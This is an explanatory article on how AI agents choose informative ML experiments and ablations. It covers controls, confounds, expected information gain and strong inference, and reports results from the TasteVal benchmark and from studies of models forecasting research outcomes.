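# Whether AI agents choose informative experiments and ablations in machine learning research

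## What makes an experiment informative

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a shell or a GPU, reading the results, and acting again. Agents can now write, run and debug most of the machine learning experiments that people specify for them. Experiment choice is the separate skill of deciding what to run and why. It includes judging which run is worth its compute, what to compare it with, and what to do if the result is surprising.

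Suppose a team has an established recipe for training a small language model, and the model averages 60 across several benchmarks. A researcher filters poor documents out of the training data and lengthens the training schedule. The new recipe scores 61. The team has enough compute for a few more runs. It could make the filter stricter, repeat the new recipe, undo one of the two changes, or run the new recipe with ten times the compute. A competent agent could code any of these in minutes, so the hard part is choosing which to run.

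### The research loop

The team's work follows the same steps as most empirical research. The team starts with a question (why did the score go up?) and hypotheses that would answer it: the filter helped, the longer schedule helped, or the score rose by chance. It then runs an experiment, gets a result, and revises its plan, usually to address a narrower question. If the filter turns out to be responsible, the team will want to know whether it works by removing bad documents or by changing the mix of topics that the model sees, and will repeat the process to find out.

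AI systems vary a good deal in how much of this loop they cover. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps of a complete cycle in the natural sciences, from selecting a problem to communicating the results. It points out that in prominent successes, such as a proposed drug for macular degeneration and large sets of candidate crystal structures, people still specified the problem, supplied the data and defined success. In the recipe example, people also chose the benchmarks before the first run.

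An agent can perfectly follow an instruction such as "train on the filtered data with the old schedule and a new seed, then report the same benchmarks" without showing whether it would have thought of the experiment itself. Two recent benchmarks therefore test experiment design separately from execution. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), the model under test designs the experiments and a fixed coding agent implements them. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests only the planning of ablations.

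Choosing informative experiments matters because uninformative ones take just as much compute to run. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, which describes how the company trained its open 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, reports more than 100 ablations. Together with debugging, they used 161,280 GPU hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run. The playbook advises teams to skip any modification that helps neither their use case nor the training process, even if they could test it well.

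### Baselines, controls, ablations, confounds and seeds

A baseline is the existing or simple method that researchers compare a new one against. Here it is the old recipe, which scored 60. The comparison is fair only if researchers put similar effort into both methods. If they tuned the learning rate for the new recipe but used the default for the old one, part of the extra point may come from the tuning.

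A control is a comparison run that differs from the main run only in the factor under test. Suppose a team filters its training data and also uses a longer training schedule than in its old recipe. To test the filter, the team needs a control with the same model and the same longer schedule but unfiltered data. A run of the old recipe cannot serve as the control because its schedule is also shorter, and that second difference, called a confound, could explain the result equally well.

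An ablation is a run with one component removed or replaced, to see how much of the result depends on it. If a new recipe combines filtered data with a longer schedule, training on filtered data with the old schedule ablates the longer schedule. The same run also shows the effect of adding only the filter to the old recipe. Of the 230 ablations that Abramovich and Chechik collected from published papers, 59% modified a component and 41% removed one.

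The seed is the number that fixes a training run's randomness, including the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds usually end with slightly different scores, so the new recipe's extra point might be due to the seed.

What counts as a confound depends on the question. For example, a data filter that removes documents also changes the proportions of topics in what remains. *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation*, AI Engineer's overview of the field, discusses a similar filter. A team deciding whether to use the filter should leave that change in, because it is part of the filter's effect. To find out whether removing bad documents helps in itself, the team first has to match the topic proportions in the filtered and unfiltered datasets. The two comparisons can give different answers that are both correct.

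Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to tuning neural networks, divides an experiment's hyperparameters into three groups: scientific hyperparameters, whose effect the experiment measures; nuisance hyperparameters, which need separate tuning in each condition for the comparison to be fair; and fixed hyperparameters, which stay constant and limit what the conclusion applies to. In the recipe example, the presence of the filter is scientific, the learning rate is a nuisance, and the model's architecture is fixed, so the team would learn the filter's effect only for that architecture.

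A fixed setting can also hide a fault, because a fault present in every run does not show up in comparisons between those runs. This happened during the training of SmolLM3. After about a trillion tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model was doing worse than its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had at the same stage. The team had already tested every change to the architecture and the data. One remaining difference was tensor parallelism, a way of splitting a model's weights across several GPUs, which the smaller model had not needed. The team then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the new setup twice, with and without tensor parallelism. The version with it did clearly worse because of a bug that gave every GPU in a group the same random seed. Hugging Face notes that the earlier 3-billion-parameter ablations had also used tensor parallelism, and that their results had made sense.

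### Expected information gain

The team can put a number on how much it expects to learn from each option. It starts by writing down how likely it finds each explanation of the extra point: 0.5 for the filter, 0.3 for the longer schedule, 0.2 for a lucky seed. The standard measure of uncertainty over such a list is Shannon entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has 0. The team's three probabilities give 1.485 bits. Expected information gain is the entropy before the run minus the expected entropy after it:

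EIG(run) = H(cause) − Σ P(outcome) × H(cause | outcome)

The sum is over the possible outcomes of the run, each weighted by how likely the team thinks it is. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces the idea of choosing experiments by this quantity to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley.

The first possible run uses the filter and the old schedule on a new seed. The calculation assumes that exactly one of the three explanations is true and that the extra point either remains in full or disappears entirely. If the filter was the cause, which has probability 0.5, the score stays at 61 and no uncertainty is left. Otherwise the score falls back to 60, and only the schedule and the seed remain as explanations. By Bayes' rule, their probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 rescale to 0.6 and 0.4, which gives an entropy of 0.971 bits. The expected entropy after the run is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.971, or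 0.485 bits. The entropy before the run was 1.485 bits, so the run yields 1 bit.

Now suppose the team repeats the complete new recipe with a new seed. With probability 0.2 the extra point disappears, and the team knows that it was luck. With probability 0.8 it survives, which leaves the filter at 0.625 and the schedule at 0.375, an entropy of 0.954 bits. The expected entropy after the run is 0.8 × 0.954, or 0.764 bits, so the run yields an expected 0.72 bits. Repeating the recipe with ten times the compute separates the explanations in the same way, even if the team already has a score for the old recipe at that scale, so it also yields 0.72 bits.

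| Run | Outcome if the filter was the cause | If the schedule was | If the seed was | Expected gain | Relative cost | Bits per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with old schedule, new seed | Gain stays | Gain vanishes | Gain vanishes | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| New recipe, new seed | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain vanishes | 0.72 bits | 1 | 0.72 |
| New recipe, new seed, ten times the compute | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain vanishes | 0.72 bits | 10 | 0.072 |

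When outcomes are clean, the expected gain equals the entropy of the outcome. A run with two possible results can yield at most 1 bit, which happens when the team considers both equally likely. Repeating the new recipe with the *same* seed would return 61 under all three explanations, so it would yield no information. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody needs to run an experiment whose outcome they can already predict exactly.

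They also describe applying the calculation to a series of runs by choosing the run with the largest expected gain, carrying it out, updating the probabilities, and choosing again. In the recipe example, two runs are always enough to find the cause, but the average number needed depends on which run comes first. The team needs 1.5 runs on average if it starts with the filter run, which is enough by itself half the time, and 1.8 if it starts with the new seed.

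A further step is to divide an experiment's informativeness by the time it takes, which can change the order in which experiments should be run. Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* recommends doing the parts of a project in order of how informative they are per unit of time. In one of its examples, two tasks must both succeed. The easy one takes 30 minutes and works 90% of the time, and the hard one takes four hours and works 40% of the time. Doing the easy task first saves 24 minutes on average, because the hard task can be skipped when the easy one fails, while doing the hard task first saves 18 minutes. If the hard task took two hours instead, it should come first.

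These figures depend on the assumed noise and probabilities. Real scores are noisy, and if the team misread one run in ten, the filter run would yield about 0.53 bits. The probabilities are judgments, so two careful people can apply the same formula and disagree about what to do next. A researcher who knows that scores on these benchmarks vary a lot might assign a probability of 0.5 to the lucky seed, 0.3 to the filter and 0.2 to the schedule. For her, the new seed is the better run, at 1 bit against 0.88 for the filter run.

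The list of hypotheses is an even weaker point, because the formula ignores explanations that nobody wrote down. For example, the filter might help only under the longer schedule, because the model needs the extra steps to benefit from cleaner data. The filter run would then return 60, and the team would wrongly blame the schedule or the seed. To detect this interaction, the team needs to run all four combinations of old and new data with old and new schedule, then check whether the filter's effect differs between the two schedules. AI Engineer warns that when every candidate explanation is wrong, an experiment that separates them can mislead. Rainforth and colleagues suggest that this dependence on a model of the experiment is arguably unavoidable, and recommend falling back on heuristics where no accurate model is possible.

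The value of a run also depends on the question. The tenfold run is a poor way to learn why the score rose, but it may be the only way to learn whether the gain lasts at larger scale. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model can be ruled out for a large one, while a change that helps needs further checking.

### Strong inference

*Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964) is the classic argument for choosing experiments by what they can exclude. Platt argued that some sciences moved much faster than others because their researchers habitually wrote down several alternative hypotheses, devised a crucial experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, ran it cleanly, and repeated the procedure on the hypotheses that survived. He described the blackboards of Francis Crick and Sydney Brenner in Cambridge, which had the latest result on the top line, two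 or three explanations beneath it, and below those the experiments or controls that could rule some of them out. His test for any proposed experiment was to ask, "what hypothesis does your experiment disprove?"

Platt's examples came from molecular biology and high-energy physics, and later critics objected that he had idealized both. His procedure applies to engineering with little change. When the training speed of the SmolLM3 run kept collapsing, the team listed three differences from its earlier tests: a larger dataset, more training steps, and possibly failing hardware. The drops continued after the team moved the data to faster local disks. They also appeared on every machine the team tried on its own, which ruled out faulty hardware. Reducing the number of steps made the drops smaller. This pointed to the program that feeds data to the model, which was building an index that grew with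 the number of steps.

All three of the recipe team's runs in the table pass Platt's test, since every outcome rules something out, so the test cannot rank them. Expected information gain also accounts for how likely each outcome is, and dividing it by cost separates the cheap repeat from the expensive one. Platt had a similar idea when he wrote of obtaining a high degree of information per unit time, though he gave no formula.

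### Raising the score or finding the cause

Many agents and engineers work by hill-climbing: they make a small change, keep it if the score rises, and repeat. Suppose the team knows of an optimizer that reliably adds half a point to any recipe. Adding it to the new recipe, on a new seed, gives an 80% chance of a new best score, 61.5. But the team would expect that result whether the filter or the schedule had helped, so they still wouldn't know which one did. The filter run is more informative, but it can only match the current best of 61, and half the time it falls to 60. A search that ranks runs by expected score will therefore put it near the bottom.

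The same holds for combining a stricter filter with an even longer schedule. An improvement is quite likely, but it would not help show whether the filter or the schedule was responsible.

Not knowing what caused an improvement can lead to wasted compute later. A lucky seed will not help the next model. A longer schedule uses extra compute in every run, while a filter may need little after its first use. A hill-climber that keeps all the changes could go on using a longer schedule that does nothing. Google warns against keeping changes just because they happened to be in a run that did well, and advises spending most of the tuning effort on gaining insight and comparatively little on greedily improving the validation score.

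Sometimes a team only needs a higher score. If it has to deliver one model by Friday and both changes fit its budget, it can keep both without finding the cause of the improvement, because the answer would not alter what it ships. Google's guide recommends switching to an automated search for the best configuration at the end of a project, once researchers know which settings matter and in what range. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch is built for a similar task. As AI Engineer describes it, the system establishes a baseline, tries changes to a training program in runs of fixed length, and keeps or discards each one. This process can produce a better program without explaining why it is better.

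## Testing experiment choice with the coding held fixed

When an agent does badly on a research task, it may have chosen poor experiments, or chosen good ones and written faulty code. You can't tell which from the final score alone. TasteVal, which P-Zero Research released in October 2026, addresses this by using the same AI agent, called the Coder, to write and run all the code for every model or person it tests. The model or person under test acts as the Researcher.

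Sherburn and Oliver Jaffe, who led the project, define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal supplies the problem, so it tests only experiment design and interpretation, which they call experimental research taste.

### One experiment from start to finish

The eight tasks are secret, to keep them out of models' training data, but Sherburn and Jaffe published an example. The Researcher starts with about 5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of raw web pages in nine languages and must select 500 million of them to train a language model with about 33.5 million parameters. The architecture and training script are fixed, but the Researcher may change settings such as the learning rate. The score is the model's average loss (how badly it predicts text) on held-out documents in the nine languages.

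The raw pages include menus, cookie notices, spam and machine translations, while the test documents are clean. Every language counts equally towards the score, but the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher therefore has to work out how strictly to filter, how to divide the 500 million tokens among the languages, and how many times training can usefully repeat the same Zulu pages.

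The published exchange begins with a baseline. The Researcher asks for an unfiltered selection in which each language gets an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens. Zulu and Basque have less text than that, so the Coder must repeat their pages to fill the share, which takes more than four passes for Zulu. The Researcher also specifies the document order, the shuffling seed and the training settings, and asks for the loss in each language and the number of times each language's text repeats.

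This run can serve as the control for a later one that filters the text, as long as the languages keep their equal shares.

Before the Coder sees the description, another model, the experiment monitor, checks it. The monitor rejects descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. For example, "Train on a balanced selection" leaves open what to do when the Zulu data runs out. The monitor also rejects descriptions that dictate code or would reveal test data. A rejection uses no GPU time, and the Researcher can revise and resubmit the description. In a check on 30 descriptions, the monitor's decisions all matched Sherburn and Jaffe's own.

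The Coder, which is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then builds the selection, trains the model and scores it on the validation and test sets. Meanwhile, the Researcher can watch the training curves, cancel the experiment, or ask questions of a model called the Liaison, which gives factual answers about the Coder's progress.

At the end, the Coder writes a report in which it may describe what it did and measured. It may not explain the result, suggest a next step or add its own ablations. A second monitor sends the report back if it contains advice or test scores. The Researcher receives the validation score and the nine separate losses, and must interpret them alone. For example, a high loss on Zulu could come from too much repetition or from poor pages, and the next experiment would have to distinguish between these causes.

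### Budgets and human experts

A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 GPU or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Only time when the GPU is working counts toward the compute budget, so reading papers and thinking about the next experiment use none of it. The Researcher works on one experiment at a time and may not stop until the budget is used up.

For comparison, 24 human experts attempted the tasks, with at least two on each. They had the same budgets and the same Coder, which was not told whether a person or a model had written the descriptions. The median expert worked for 67 hours, and none ran out of clock time.

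The baseline is the best expert attempt on each task. Each task had three attempts on average, so this baseline is harder to match than a typical expert's result. Sherburn and Jaffe report that human performance varied a lot.

The setup was less natural for the experts than for the models. In the best expert runs, the monitor rejected an average of 5.6 descriptions, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the study. Most of the experts' rejections were for leaving out necessary details. Experts improved with practice, with 69% fewer rejections per proposed experiment in the last ten GPU hours than in the first ten. Because rejections used no compute, they probably did little to lower the experts' measured efficiency.

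### What the two scores measure

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert baseline needs to reach a score divided by the compute the model needs to reach it. If the expert takes 40 GPU hours to reach a certain loss and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model takes all 40 hours to reach a loss that the expert reached in 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

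The ratio can only be calculated at a score that both sides reached. Once a model has passed the expert's best result, a direct comparison measures how quickly it got there but ignores any further improvement. Very weak models may never match even the expert's first submission. Sherburn and Jaffe therefore compare each model with whichever of three references is closest in release date: GPT-4, the experts (who are assigned the release date of Opus 4.8) or Opus 5.0. They then convert the result into a multiple of the expert baseline, using models that can be compared with both neighboring references.

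A separate measure, the performance multiplier, depends only on the test score after the full 40 hours. A naive solution scores 0 on this measure, and the best expert scores 1.

Sherburn and Jaffe tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table gives a selection of their results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score | Experiments proposed per run |
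|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) | 85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) | 37 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) | 23 |
| Best human expert per task | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) | 25 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) | 24 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) | 24 |

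Opus 5.5 therefore needed less than half as much compute as the best expert to reach the same score. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also have multipliers above 1, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. A different set of eight tasks could give a noticeably different multiplier for Opus 5.5.

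The models were also much cheaper than the experts. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. Both figures include GPU time and the fees for every model involved, and the expert figure also includes the expert's time at $119 an hour. Sherburn and Jaffe point out that agents might do even better if they could spend as much as the experts.

Experiment counts are harder to compare because experts usually made a single change per experiment, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one. Bundling makes it harder to drop an idea halfway through. Fable 5.1 cancelled about 0.6 experiments per run, compared with 5.4 in the best expert runs, and mostly because of bugs. It also rarely repeated a training run with a new seed, whereas the strongest experts did so from the start. A model can therefore match or beat the experts' scores while taking less care over what each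 result means.

### Why the two trends differ

Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 that month, it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores show no such acceleration, having doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8).

Both can be true because progress on a task slows as the score rises. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.85 after 10 GPU hours, 0.95 after 20 and 1.00 after 40. One model needs all 40 hours to reach 0.85, so its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. In the same 40 hours, its successor reaches 0.95, for a multiplier of 0.5, and the next model reaches 1.00, for a multiplier of 1. The multiplier doubled twice, while the final score rose by 12% and then by 5%. A fourth model that reaches 1.00 in 20 hours doubles the multiplier again, even if its score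 barely improves in the remaining 20 hours.

The actual results have the same pattern. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, while the final score rose by a factor of 1.6, from 0.70 to 1.14.

The compute multiplier shows how much compute a model would save a laboratory that is short of GPUs and wants results its experts could also get, which is why forecasters use it. The final score is more relevant if the laboratory wants results its experts could not get with the same budget, and by that measure the best models are only modestly ahead of the experts. Sherburn and Jaffe found no clear evidence that a longer budget would have let the experts overtake the models.

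The evidence for a sudden change in the compute multiplier is fairly strong. A single trend fits the data poorly, and the break appears in nearly all the alternative analyses Sherburn and Jaffe tried. Its date is less certain. When they resampled the data, the break fell on the release of GPT-5.2 in only 48% of samples, and usually on a nearby release in the rest. The evidence that final scores had no such break is weaker. Their test placed the most likely break on the same day in December 2025, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.12).

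Part of the improvement comes from how models use the end of their budget. Older models such as o1 often found one working solution and then spent the remaining time adjusting its settings. After the 30th GPU hour, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their chosen submission, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

### One agent in both roles

Separating the Researcher from the Coder might make models look worse than they are. A researcher who writes the code also reads the logs and may notice something odd in the data that no report mentions. To check, Sherburn and Jaffe had Opus 4.8 do both jobs on all eight tasks, with six runs per task.

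The agent's compute multiplier was 0.80 on its own and 0.84 with a separate Coder. The ratio between the two has a 95% interval of 0.69 to 1.67, so the experiment found no effect but does not rule out a fairly large one in either direction. The agent's behavior changed more than its results. On its own, it did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often, and it was slightly more likely to chase random variation in the validation score. It also cost about half as much, at $101 per run compared with $190.

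This check is reassuring about the main results, at least for Opus 4.8. Sherburn and Jaffe did not repeat it with the stronger models, which might make better use of direct access to the code.

### More thinking between experiments

Thinking uses no GPU time, so a Researcher can try to replace some experiments with thought. Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at its low reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum.

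Sherburn and Jaffe then tested even more thinking. They modified the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and rules, so that Opus 5.0 had to keep working while an experiment ran until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. On six tasks, this made it 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the ordinary maximum setting but cost 53% more. That gain equals about 1.4 months of progress in new models at the current rate. However, the interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect.

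The transcripts suggest how it could have helped. The model often wrote down numerical predictions before results came in, listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment, and searched the literature more widely. It also cancelled more experiments, 3.4 per run compared with 1.25 at the ordinary maximum setting. Stopping an experiment once its first results rule it out leaves more of the 40 hours for the next one.

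### How original the solutions were

A high multiplier could come from new ideas or from skilful use of old ones. Sherburn and Jaffe sorted 540 official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes. A *tuned* submission adjusts the settings of an existing recipe. A *composed* one combines published methods in a way nobody had before. A *modified* one changes the structure of at least one published method, and an *invented* one has at least one structural part not found in the literature. In the multilingual task, trying several learning rates would be tuning, while combining a published quality filter with a published rule for mixing languages would be composition.

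None of the 540 submissions was invented, and a search through about 1,600 further experiments, including rejected and failed ones, from the most successful runs found no inventions. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, while most from runs with higher multipliers were composed. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol, with at most one in 30 for any earlier model.

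The experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so the experts invented no new methods either. People do invent new methods in machine learning, which suggests that the experts had little reason to try with 40 GPU hours and a well-defined problem. TasteVal's results therefore show that models have become good at choosing and combining known methods, but are weak evidence of whether models could invent one. Sherburn and Jaffe warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas.

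A model, Fable 5.0, assigned the labels and could search the web for up to 100 steps per submission. If it too readily accepted loosely related papers as precedents, it could have missed some inventions, but this would have affected the experts' labels too.

### Taste or optimization of a metric

A skeptic could object that TasteVal measures how well a Researcher optimizes a metric, not its taste. A Researcher gets full credit for selecting documents that lower the loss, even if it never identified which filter was responsible, because TasteVal doesn't grade its explanation. An ablation that identified the cause in the last GPU hour would earn no credit.

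*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a LessWrong forum post that links to TasteVal as an example of benchmarks for automated AI research, makes a related point about "number-go-up" tasks, which have a numerical result that anyone can check. Frmsaul argues that even if all of these tasks were automated, people would still have to decide which metrics are worth maximizing and why.

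The limited budget is a partial answer, because a Researcher with 40 hours on one GPU cannot try every filter and every mix of languages. Learning why one selection worked should therefore help it choose the next. TasteVal rewards informative experiments to the extent that they lead to a better score within the time limit. Choosing experiments that improve the score is a narrower skill than finding out what is true, but it involves more than trying changes at random.

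Sherburn and Jaffe accept much of the objection. They attribute most of the progress on their tasks to better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods. They also say that TasteVal may overstate models' ability, partly because its scoring is fast and has little noise, and its validation data comes from the same distribution as its test data. Researchers at the frontier usually have to build their own, imperfect measure of progress.

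They tested how much this matters by withholding the metric on four tasks. The Researcher knew a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and had no validation set, validation scores or scoring function. If the multilingual task had such a variant, the Researcher might not know that Zulu counted as much as Mandarin, and would have to guess what the test documents looked like.

| Model | Metric available | Metric withheld | Share retained (95% interval) |
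|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% (19–104%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% (13–110%) |

The compute multipliers roughly halved, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, since both intervals include 100%. The multipliers also compare a model without the metric to experts who had it. If the experts would also have needed twice the compute without the metric, Opus 5.0 would still be about level with them.

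The drop supports the objection, because it shows that part of the models' success depends on having a score to improve. But if the strongest form of the objection were true, performance would have collapsed, and Opus 5.0 still reached about half of the expert baseline's efficiency without a score. In almost every run, both models built their own evaluation set. Opus 5.0 often chose public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the test score poorly. Deciding what to measure is part of designing an experiment, and the newer model seems to have been better at it.

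Even without the metric, the Researcher was working on a problem that someone else had chosen and that had a definite final score. Models do less well when the standard is researchers' judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences. On 92 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. A later version of the model, Fable 5.1, has a multiplier of 1.72 on TasteVal.

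*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice of problems and methods more directly. It gave six models the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad direction but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests use human choices as the standard, so a model that had a better idea than the researchers would lose points for it. TasteVal avoids that problem because a lower loss is better whoever thought of the experiment, but only for questions that already come with a score.

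## Forecasting a result before running the experiment

In TasteVal, as in most laboratories, a correct prediction takes far fewer resources than the run it replaces. In the recipe example, a run with two equally likely results yields 1 bit of information, but if the team is already 95% sure of the result, the run yields only 0.29 bits on average. Good forecasts let the team skip runs with predictable results and use its compute for the uncertain ones.

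Skipping runs with predictable results only works if the team knows how accurate its forecasts are. If results it calls 95% certain happen only 70% of the time, a run it skipped would have provided 0.88 bits of information on average.

Researchers have tested whether AI models can pick the better of two ideas, predict a score, and attach the right level of confidence to their predictions. This last skill is called calibration. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster makes predictions with 70% confidence, 70% of them come true.

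### Picking the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for forecasting experimental results. Each question describes a research goal and two competing ideas, such as two methods for getting a language model to ignore its safety training. The ideas are compared on at least three benchmarks, and the forecaster predicts which one will win on more of them. Both ideas come from the same paper, so differences between laboratories' setups cannot decide the winner.

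Their system combines a tool that finds and summarizes related papers with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that they trained further on 6,000 pairs of ideas. It was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea that appeared after GPT-4.1's original training data ends. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. To get a pair right, the system had to choose the correct idea in both orderings of the pair, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

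Wen and colleagues compared the system with people on 45 pairs from five topics in natural language processing (NLP), recruiting five researchers for each topic. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic gives 27 pairs (60%), but this overstates the researchers' accuracy because it selects them by their results on the same pairs.

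The test is so small that the system's true accuracy on such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 77%, and its lead over the best researchers is two pairs. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, much less than they would spend choosing their own project. The result is more convincing as evidence that the task is hard for people. Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, but people tossing coins in groups of five would agree with it about 69% of the time, because each person's vote is part of the majority.

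Published papers are also an unusual sample, since ideas that fail often go unpublished. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, half from an AI system and half from NLP researchers. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. Pairing each idea with its baseline and removing ties left 33 pairs, and the system picked the better method in 21 of them (63.6%). Guessing at random would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the skill carries over to new ideas.

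*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, May 2026) showed that much smaller models can learn the task. Mule and colleagues collected 11,488 pairs from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods by their benchmark scores. They also counted a model as right on a pair only if it answered correctly in both orders. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was right on 20% of the test pairs before training and 77.1% afterwards. GPT-5, without special training, got 61.1%.

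The small model's advantage was limited to ideas like those it was trained on. Its training and test ideas came from the same leaderboards and years, so it could learn which kinds of methods tend to do well on a given benchmark. On 705 pairs from outside NLP, in areas such as speech synthesis, it fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0%, while the best small model reached 49.1%. It also got 67.5% on a version of Wen and colleagues' test set, compared with 77% for their own system. Mule and colleagues had trained this model to give reasons, but these were often superficial, such as that an idea was more recent when neither description had a date. A model can therefore forecast fairly well without being able to explain usefully why one idea is better.

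*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two models could predict which of two complete machine learning programs written by agents would do better on hidden test data. The better model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 61.5% of the time. Running both programs and comparing their validation scores identified the better one only 72.2% of the time. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had to pick the best of five programs, it was right 31% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

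### Predicting the score

A team that knows which of two ideas is better still does not know whether the difference is worth the compute. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues therefore asked models to predict actual scores. They took eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests, and started each from a working program that ranked near the middle of the leaderboard. Three models proposed and implemented changes, producing 288 ideas. The researchers asked for half of the ideas to worsen the score while still looking reasonable, so that a forecaster could not do well by always predicting an improvement.

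Five models predicted each new score from the program, its score, the idea and the changed code. The competitions use different metrics, so Bansal and colleagues divided every change by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes in that competition. The table covers the 269 ideas left after they removed failed runs and unusable predictions. R², which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common. The last column follows from the two before it, as explained below.

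| Forecaster | Direction right | R² | Rise in forecast per 1σ of actual change | Rise in actual change per 1σ of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61σ | 0.80σ |
| Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57σ | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56σ | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25σ | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21σ | 0.62σ |

Under a simple statistical model, running the idea a forecaster ranks highest yields a fraction √R² of the gain from running the best idea, with both gains measured relative to the average idea. This fraction is about 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3, so their forecasts are useful for deciding which experiments to run first but can't replace the experiments.

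Individual forecasts could be close to the actual result or wrong about its direction. In a competition to predict which requests for free pizza would succeed, Fable 5.1 suggested adding a column showing whether the giver's username was known. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96σ, and the actual gain was 2.75σ. In a competition to identify dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed stronger regularization (a penalty on large weights) of the initial classifier, intending to lower the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a drop of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1.00σ.

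Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, for example, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2σ. But even an ideal forecaster would underestimate the largest changes somewhat, because they are partly unpredictable and because each idea ran only once, so some of the measured change is noise.

Someone choosing a run has to reason from the forecast to the likely result, while the published slope runs from result to forecast. For straight-line fits, the slopes in the two directions multiply to give R², so the slope needed here is R² divided by the published slope. For Opus 5.5 this is 0.49/0.61, or 0.80, meaning that an extra 1σ in its forecast went with only 0.80σ of extra actual change. By this measure the forecasts were somewhat too extreme, and a team using them should shrink them.

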